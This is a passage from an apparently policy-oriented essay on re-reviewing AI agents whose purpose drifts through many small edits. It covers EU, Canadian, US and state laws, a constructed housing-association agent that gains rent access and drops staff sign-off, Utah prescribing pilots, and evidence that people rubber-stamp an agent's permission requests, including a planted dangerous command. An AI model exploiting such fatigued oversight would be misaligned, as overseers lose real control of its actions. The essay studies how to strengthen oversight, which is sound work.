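The AI Act's test depends on which changes the provider foresaw in its first assessment, so a provider can reduce its later work by writing that assessment broadly. The FDA's advance change plans offer a similar benefit, but the FDA reviews each plan, whereas many providers would check their own under the AI Act.

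A change to one system can also affect others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's surgical risk score feeds a tool that advises on anaesthesia and another that monitors whether patients get worse after surgery. The supplier updates the score to make it more accurate for elderly patients, as its change plan allows. The other two tools have not changed, but the scores they receive now have a different meaning from the ones their makers tested them on. Agents that pass results to each other could cause the same problem.

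According to the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, after a substantial modification a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change didn't affect.

To address slow drift, Schnurr also suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, an option to be weighed against the cost of compliance. The suggestion is more notable because the paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping routine updates outside the rules.

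### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses, which include employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay also covers Article 25, so an owner who gives an agent a high-risk purpose today doesn't yet have a provider's duties.

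Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was in use before a cut-off date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but that was the original start date, so owners should check the amended article. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private company's agent that drifted into a high-risk use before the cut-off might remain exempt until someone redesigned it, and it is unclear whether rewriting its instructions would count as a change of design.

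In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Schnurr suggests that guidance on substantial modification could sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. The examples include revised system prompts, new data sources and changes to human oversight, all of which an agent's owner might introduce.

### Giving an agent a second database under the GDPR

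The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to any agent that handles personal data, high-risk or not. Its purpose limitation principle requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and prohibits later use of the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility.

If the housing association is in Ireland and connects its agent to the rent ledger, its legal duties depend on what the agent does with the ledger.

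| Factor | Quoting a tenant's balance in a reply | Scoring how likely tenants are to fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, because the ledger exists to manage rent accounts | Fairly close for the ledger, but weak for emails about repairs |
| Context, including the relationship between the parties | Tenants expect their landlord to know their balance | Tenants depend on the landlord for a home and would not expect a repair request to count against them |
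| Nature of the data | Payment records | Payment records and emails, some of which mention illness |
| Possible consequences | A quicker answer, or a balance sent to the wrong person | Eviction proceedings |
| Safeguards | The agent can open only the account of the tenant who wrote | A clerk's check, until the team drops it |

Quoting the balance is probably compatible with the original purpose and may not even be a new one. Scoring is much harder to justify. Landlords have always used their ledgers to pursue arrears, so a score based only on payments might be compatible, but one that also draws on tenants' emails probably would not be. The association would then need the tenants' consent or a specific law allowing the new use. Even if the use is compatible, the association has to tell tenants about the new purpose before the new use begins.

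Each new use is compared with the purpose for which the organisation first collected the data, even if the use has changed in twenty small steps since then. However, an organisation that described its original purpose loosely will find most later uses easier to justify.

Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company, copied customers' data into a test database while it fixed a fault, and then failed to delete the copy. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that using the data for testing could be compatible with the original purpose, but that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the testing required. An owner who connects an agent to a database for a trial should likewise decide when to disconnect it.

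The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Such processing includes systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must review the processing against that assessment when the risk changes. Quoting balances might not need an assessment, but scoring tenants for the arrears team almost certainly would. Dropping the clerk's check would then require a review, because it raises the risk even though the data and stated purpose stay the same.

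A score's legal status can also change with how other people use it. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the same court ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan. On that reasoning, the housing agent's score could become an automated decision once the arrears team began to draw strongly on it, even if nobody edited the agent. The GDPR prohibits such decisions, with limited exceptions.

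### Canada's rule and US federal guidance

As worded in April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required federal departments to review and update a system's Algorithmic Impact Assessment on a schedule, "including when the functionality or scope of the automated decision system changes", and to publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that after a significant modification, a department must verify that the system still complies. In practice, the department must complete a new and updated assessment, and may also need to revise privacy, security and legal documents.

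"Functionality or scope" is a low threshold. It would cover a new scoring function and probably a new group of people, without requiring proof that the change was dangerous. But the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, and departments must complete the first assessment before such a system goes into production. An agent that began by sorting emails might therefore have no assessment to update, and it would start to influence decisions after the point when departments normally complete the first one.

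American federal agencies have a looser duty under OMB's Memorandum M-25-21. Before deploying AI for a high-impact use, they must complete an impact assessment that covers the intended purpose and plans for reassessment. They must also design their monitoring to detect changes to the system, its data or the context in which people use it. The memorandum leaves the schedule to each agency, whereas the 2024 memorandum it replaced required human review at least once a year and after significant modifications.

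### California's 45 days

California's regulations set the most precise deadline. The *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (California Office of Administrative Law, 2025) records their approval, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses must assess the risks of certain activities, including using automated technology for significant decisions, before starting them. After a material change, they must update the assessment as soon as feasible, and within 45 calendar days at most, according to the text published by the state's privacy agency (CPPA, 2026).

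A change is material if it creates a new negative impact on consumers' privacy, makes a known one more likely or more severe, or weakens a safeguard. Examples include a change of purpose and a risk that consumers raise, for instance through numerous complaints, so a business may have to update its assessment even when it has not changed anything itself. A commercial landlord that has assessed a tenant-scoring system would probably have to update the assessment after removing a clerk's check, because that weakens a safeguard.

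The deadline is long compared with how often teams edit their agents. If a team makes a material change every three weeks, as often as the housing team made its edits, it will make two more before the update for the first is due. One update could cover all three changes, but by then they may already have affected tenants.

Some other requirements would make drift easier to see. A business can't describe its purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services". It must involve the employees who take part in the processing and name the people who approved the assessment. One of those people must have authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead, so someone is accountable, though not necessarily independent. The business must also review each assessment at least every three years and keep every version for as long as the processing continues or for five years, whichever is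 longer.

California's narrow test for automated decisions weakens the assessment duty at the first step, because an agent that merely influences an official may never need an assessment on that ground. Businesses also have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026 and are still running, according to Workplace Privacy Report.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's repealed 2024 AI law would have required an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the obligations that the replacement law dropped. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by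 xAI could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly kept the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" and defined it as a deliberate change that materially alters a system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Anyone whose modification brings a system under the law can become its developer, who must inform the organisations that use it. But the law exempts from the developer's duties those who develop and use a system internally without making it available to others for consequential decisions. Most owners of internal agents would therefore have only a deployer's duties.

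Those duties begin when the agent's output materially influences a consequential decision. The deployer must notify people before using the system in this way. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to request corrections and human review. It must also keep compliance records, which may include version identifiers and changelogs, for three years after each decision. An owner with good change records could show which version of an agent affected a particular tenant.

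Vendors must tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time, but only if they marketed, configured or licensed the system for consequential decisions. A company that sells a general-purpose agent may not have to notify a landlord who turned it into a scoring tool.

### Which laws would catch a slow series of edits

| Law | Trigger | Each change or the total | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
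| AI Act: new purpose | The system becomes high-risk | The resulting purpose, however many edits led to it | Before the high-risk use starts; applies from December 2027 for listed uses | Conformity assessment and technical documentation |
| AI Act: substantial modification | An unforeseen change affects compliance or the assessed purpose | Comparison with the original assessment, but no explicit rule for adding up changes | Before the modified system goes into use; same start date for listed uses | New assessment and updated documentation |
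| GDPR | A new purpose for personal data, or a change in risk | Comparison with the purpose of collection | Before the new use; review when the risk changes | Evidence of compliance, and an impact assessment if the risk is high |
| Canada's directive | A change in functionality or scope | Each change, plus scheduled reviews | No fixed number of days | Updated and published impact assessment |
| US federal memorandum | A high-impact use | Continuing monitoring | Assessment before deployment; later reviews on the agency's schedule | Impact assessment |
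| California | A material change to an assessed activity | Each change, plus a review every three years | 45 calendar days | Updated risk assessment |
| Colorado | Output materially influences a consequential decision | The resulting use | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision | Records kept for three years after the decision |

In theory, the GDPR is the best suited to catching slow drift. It tests new uses of personal data against the purpose the data was collected for, even if the agent's settings haven't changed. It would have given the housing association a reason to stop when the scores appeared in week 9, and another when the arrears team began choosing eviction cases by score. It is less useful against drift that involves no personal data or stays within a broadly worded purpose.

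Canada's directive would catch many small functional changes early if the system had already been assessed. California's rules would catch a harmful change to an assessed system, though possibly six weeks late, and a series of changes that each seemed immaterial could go unexamined until the three-year review.

The AI Act's rule on new purposes and Colorado's law both depend on the system's current use. An owner can't avoid them by splitting a change into small edits, but they provide no warning before the agent reaches the regulated use. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification involves a comparison with the original assessment, which should expose accumulated change. However, an owner who considers each update separately could keep concluding that the change isn't substantial.

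All these laws rely on the organisation to notice the change first. None sets a limit on how much an agent can change in total from a baseline before its owner must reassess it.

No regulator or court appears to have decided a case about an agent whose purpose changed through a series of edits. Nobody can yet enforce Article 25 against the owner of such an agent, and Colorado's law has not taken effect. California's businesses don't have to send the agency their first summary information until April 2028, although the agency can demand a full assessment at any time and must receive it within 30 days. European authorities have long enforced purpose limitation, but the Digi case, for example, concerned one identifiable copy of a database. A regulator pursuing the housing association would have to decide which of several modest edits made the use incompatible, and would probably need the association's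 own change records to do so.

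## Setting re-review thresholds and carrying out the re-review

With no legal limit on total change, the owner has to decide when a re-review is due. Four kinds of rule are available.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Change of any kind, including new uses that involve no edit | Whatever happens between dates, until the next one | A full re-review even if nothing has changed |
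| Hard trigger | A listed event, before it takes effect if the platform holds the edit | Events nobody listed | More re-reviews as the list grows |
| Cumulative threshold | Small edits that add up | One small edit that changes the purpose, and uses that involve no edit | Someone has to score each edit against the baseline |
| Expiring approval | The same as a fixed date, plus agents that nobody looks after any more | Whatever happens before the approval expires | The agent stops if the re-review is late |

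If the association schedules a re-review for January and misses it, the agent keeps running, whereas an approval that expires in January stops the agent until somebody justifies restarting it. Expiry is therefore the stronger rule, but stopping the agent can hurt people who rely on it, and a manager facing an imminent shutdown may renew the approval without reading anything.

Scheduled review dates alone are a weak defence for an agent whose owner edits it every few weeks. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. It found that firms which managed risk continuously tended to have more successful changes than firms which did so periodically or ad hoc. This is a correlation, and the more successful firms may have differed in other ways too.

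### Eight edits to a repairs agent

In this constructed example, a housing association approves an agent, different from the one that sorted tenants' emails, to answer questions about repairs and book visits. The agent's owner makes eight edits in six months. Someone scores each edit by how much it changes the agent from the previous version, and any edit that scores 2 or more goes to re-review.

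| Edit | What changes | Score against the previous version | Total from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up a home's repair history | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | It asks whether anyone in the home is vulnerable | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | It ranks repairs by urgency | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | It looks up the tenant's rent account | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | It notes arrears in its summaries | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | It suggests next steps for tenants in arrears | 1 | 6 |
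| 7 | It sends the summaries to the income team, which collects rent | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | It sends low-risk letters without staff sign-off | 1 | 8 |

No single edit reaches 2, so the per-edit limit never triggers a re-review. A limit of 4 measured from the baseline would trigger one at the fourth edit, when the agent gains access to rent accounts, two edits before it starts recommending action against tenants. Nobody depends on the agent's access to rent data yet, so the association can still remove it easily.

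A hard trigger for recommending action on a particular person fires at the sixth edit, and an annual review comes after the eighth. If the edits are evenly spaced, the agent starts making recommendations around week 20 and continues for about 32 weeks before the review.

The longer list of hard triggers suggested for screening edits would fire sooner than a single narrow trigger, which fires late for this agent. Rent accounts are a new source of data about individuals, so the list would fire by the fourth edit. A strict reader could find a trigger in all eight edits, since a repair history can reveal a good deal about a tenant and ranking repairs also ranks the people waiting for them. The association could keep the long list and avoid almost constant re-reviews by holding edits back so that the panel reviews several at once.

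The cumulative rule's result depends heavily on the limit. The last column assumes that every re-review ends in approval and resets the total to zero.

| Limit | First re-review | Timing relative to the first recommendations | Re-reviews in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Edit 2 | Four edits before | 4 |
| 3 | Edit 3 | Three edits before | 2 |
| 4 | Edit 4 | Two edits before | 2 |
| 5 | Edit 5 | One edit before | 1 |
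| 6 | Edit 6 | At the same edit | 1 |
| 8 | Edit 8 | Two edits after | 1 |
| 9 | None | Never | 0 |

If each re-review takes four people one day, a limit of 2 requires 16 working days of staff time in six months, and a limit of 4 requires eight.

The scores matter as much as the limit. If the scorer gives the repair history and the urgency ranking 0 because they seem too routine to count, the total reaches 4 only at the sixth edit, when the recommendations begin. If the scorer gives the rent lookup 2 instead of 1, even the per-edit limit triggers a re-review at the fourth edit.

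No published data exist for calibrating such scores, so nobody can say that 4 is a better limit than 3 or 6 for real agents. Reviewers may also disagree on the scores. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately on how risky 125 individual agent actions were, and judging a change of purpose may well be harder.

Every edit in the example scores 1, so a plain count of edits would give the same result without a scorer. But an owner could keep the count low by making all eight changes in one edit. Either measure should reflect how the current agent differs from the baseline, so if the owner later removes the repair history lookup, the total should fall by one.

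An owner can set a rough local threshold using past edits. People from outside the team would read the edit histories of several agents and mark the point in each at which they would have wanted a re-review. The owner would then choose a threshold that would have triggered a re-review before most of those points. Nobody appears to have tested this method, and a handful of histories would give only a crude estimate.

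Combining the rules makes sense because a cumulative limit can't detect a new use that involves no edit, and an expiry date can't stop a dangerous edit made before it. An owner with little time could drop the scores and keep a list of hard triggers and a 12-month expiry date.

### Who takes part and what they test

Four people could re-review the repairs agent at the fourth edit: someone who can read its configuration, a housing officer who deals with arrears, the association's data protection officer, and a chair from outside the repairs and income teams. The owner should explain the edits but have no vote. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this kind of separation for people who oversee agents' output. The panel also needs the power to stop the agent, because the lawyers who examined Robodebt had no power to stop that scheme.

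The panel should consult people who would feel the effects, including tenants who have been in arrears. It should also ask the staff who receive the output what they do with it.

Utah's experience shows that the choice of people to consult can matter. The state lets companies test AI under temporary agreements that relax particular rules, and one agreement allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state now presents proposals to a working group of the board before approving them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Independent clinicians also review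 each proposal, and most applicants have to revise theirs several times.

The panel first compares the present agent with the baseline and lists every difference. It then tests the agent as a whole, because edits can interact. The repairs agent can rank repairs and read rent accounts, so it might start ranking tenants in debt lower. To check this, the panel could run 50 past repair requests twice each, first with the rent paid up and then with £900 owing. If the ranking changes, tenants who owe money may wait longer for repairs. Testing the urgency ranking before the agent had access to rent accounts could not have revealed this.

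The panel should also compare how the baseline and the current version answer the same past messages, and ask whether anyone still needs each addition. If an edit removes a human check, as the eighth one does, the panel needs to know what that check was catching. It can plant known errors in draft letters and count how many the staff correct. The check is useful if they correct most of the errors and weak if they correct few, but a weak check doesn't mean the letters are safe without it.

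### Four outcomes and one way to reset the baseline

A re-review ends in approval, limits, rollback or withdrawal. If the panel approves the repairs agent, it carries on under a purpose statement that now covers rent accounts. If the panel sets limits, the agent might be allowed to look up a balance when a tenant asks for it, but not to mention arrears in a summary. A rollback restores an earlier version, here the one without rent access. Withdrawal means switching the agent off and giving tenants another way to book repairs.

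Limits seem the best outcome at the fourth edit, because tenants may well want to check their balance while booking a repair. The choice is harder by the annual review, because a rollback would stop new recommendations, but the income team would still have the old summaries and tenants would already have received letters. The association would also have to find the people affected and reconsider its decisions about them.

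The baseline should change only when the panel approves the agent, with or without limits, and the new baseline should be the exact version the panel tested. After a rollback, the existing baseline stays in place. A manager's signature, a successful model upgrade or a year without complaints doesn't justify a new baseline.

Suppose a manager glances at the repairs agent after the fourth edit, sees nothing wrong and resets the total to zero. The next four edits add arrears to the summaries, suggest next steps, bring in the income team and remove the staff sign-off. The total reaches 4 again only at the eighth edit. The next reviewer will also compare the agent with a version that already reads rent accounts, so nobody will ask whether the agent should be reading them.

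A full re-review also sets the total back to zero, but by then the panel has written down what the agent may do with rent data. If the new statement prohibits the agent from informing action on arrears, the suggestions in the sixth edit conflict with it and someone can stop them, even though the total is only 2. A reset without that work lets the drift start again from a more dangerous point. If reviewers have time to examine only the fourth edit, they can approve it but should leave the total at 4, so that the fifth edit also forces a re-review.

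### Edits approved in advance

A cumulative limit becomes unworkable if every correction counts towards it. Suppose the owner of the repairs agent also makes 32 routine edits in the same six months. If each of the 40 edits scored 1, a limit of 4 would trigger ten re-reviews. If the panel had approved the routine kinds of edit in advance, only the other eight would count, and the limit would trigger two re-reviews.

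The FDA's change control plans work in a similar way for medical devices. For the repairs agent, a short list might include:

- a new edition of the repairs handbook, if the agent still answers 50 fixed questions correctly
- changes to opening hours or contractors' phone numbers
- rewording that leaves the agent's decisions on a fixed set of old messages unchanged

These edits still go in the change record. An edit that fails its test loses its advance approval and counts like any other.

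People will be tempted to stretch the categories. A new edition of the handbook could add a chapter on refusing non-urgent repairs to tenants in arrears, and the agent might pass all 50 questions because none of them involves rent. The panel should therefore exclude new subjects from the category, reconsider the list at each re-review, and have the list expire with the approval.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

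Utah has a working example of a staged threshold, in which an AI system is given more freedom as evidence about it builds up. Nolla Health's system diagnoses mild acne in adults and prescribes topical treatments from a fixed list. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

| Stage | Patients | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
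| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of cases each month, plus any with an adverse event or a disagreement |

The patient numbers come from the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which matches the state's description of the checks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3.

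The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. To move on, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If it misses a target, it stays at its current stage, but a severe adverse event puts every prescription back under human review.

The numbers give only moderate assurance. Even if 3% of patients had a serious adverse event, a group of 100 patients would have none about one time in 20. With 500 patients, the same chance corresponds to a rate of 0.6%. In stage 3, a single bad prescription that nobody reports has about a one in ten chance of being in the monthly sample. The agreement target may not be demanding, because Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations before the pilot.

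These stages test whether the system does one job well enough to need less checking. They would not reveal that it had taken on another job, so Utah controls that separately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its permission to offer anything that its written proposal doesn't specify. The proposal can change only through a written amendment that all the parties sign. A new baseline could likewise require a written amendment signed by both the agent's owner and the chair of the re-review panel.

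The agreement also expires after 12 months. The state may grant up to two extensions of a year each, but none is automatic.

Agents' owners can also learn from a change to the Doctronic agreement. Originally, Doctronic's system could qualify for less checking once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Now it must fill 250 within a group of medicines before that group can qualify. Under the old rule, the system could have filled mostly common prescriptions and then qualified for less checking on medicines it had hardly handled. The housing association faces the same problem with its eighth edit. If staff have approved 250 letters, of which 240 confirm appointments and ten mention arrears, the association has little evidence about arrears letters. It should set a separate threshold for each type of letter.

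Nolla's pilot began only in autumn 2026, so it can't yet show whether these stages are long enough.

### Whether approval slows work or becomes a habit

Software teams have good reason to distrust approval boards. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, found that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team slowed delivery, and found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. It recommends peer review and automated tests, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

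The British financial firms had similar trouble. Their change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none in 2019. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for changes overall. The FCA questioned whether the boards provided much assurance. Neither figure proves the boards were useless, because teams may fix weak proposals before a board sees them, and major changes are harder to get right. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also had fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. The regulator found that smaller, more frequent releases were associated with greater success, which is consistent with DORA's findings.

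Both bodies measured whether changes broke something, so both would count an edit that gave an agent a new purpose as a success if it worked. Their evidence is therefore a strong warning about cost and delay, but it is of little use in judging whether an outside panel can recognise a new purpose. DORA objects that outside reviewers may not understand a change's implications, which is a serious problem when they have to judge whether code will fail. But if the question is whether a repairs agent should help to collect debts, the team that wants the feature may be too close to it, and a colleague on the same team probably shares its aims.

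The evidence on habit is more worrying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to take a single action. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through such requests, one of which Anthropic had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity has also named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argues that people should review only the actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact.

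Users of the same coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people engage more with an occasional decision about a whole piece of work than with a stream of small ones. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. A cumulative limit takes advantage of this greater engagement, because a panel that meets twice in six months to review the whole repairs agent has more reason to read carefully than a manager who approves eight small edits.

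How the panel sees the edits also affects how closely it reviews them. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight of AI to the apparent stakes and the time they had. Some kept prompting and approving while checking only whether the final result worked. Each of the eight edits looks minor by itself, so reviewers who saw them one at a time would probably give each little thought. A single page comparing the current agent with the baseline makes the stakes much clearer.

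To test whether a panel is still paying attention, the chair could add an invented edit to the papers, such as one that ranks tenants by how often they complain, and remove it before anything goes live. An owner can't tell this from the approval rate, because a run of approvals may mean only that the edits were good. If the panel approves the invented edit, the association should change the panel's members or give them more time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planted errors and rotation for people who check agents' output, but nobody appears to have tried either on a re-review panel.

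The association can leave the last permitted version running while the panel considers the next edit, so tenants can keep booking repairs. But if the panel spent a month reviewing the question about vulnerability, an elderly tenant without heating might spend that month in the ordinary queue. The panel therefore needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days. If it misses the deadline, the edit should go to a senior manager instead of taking effect automatically.
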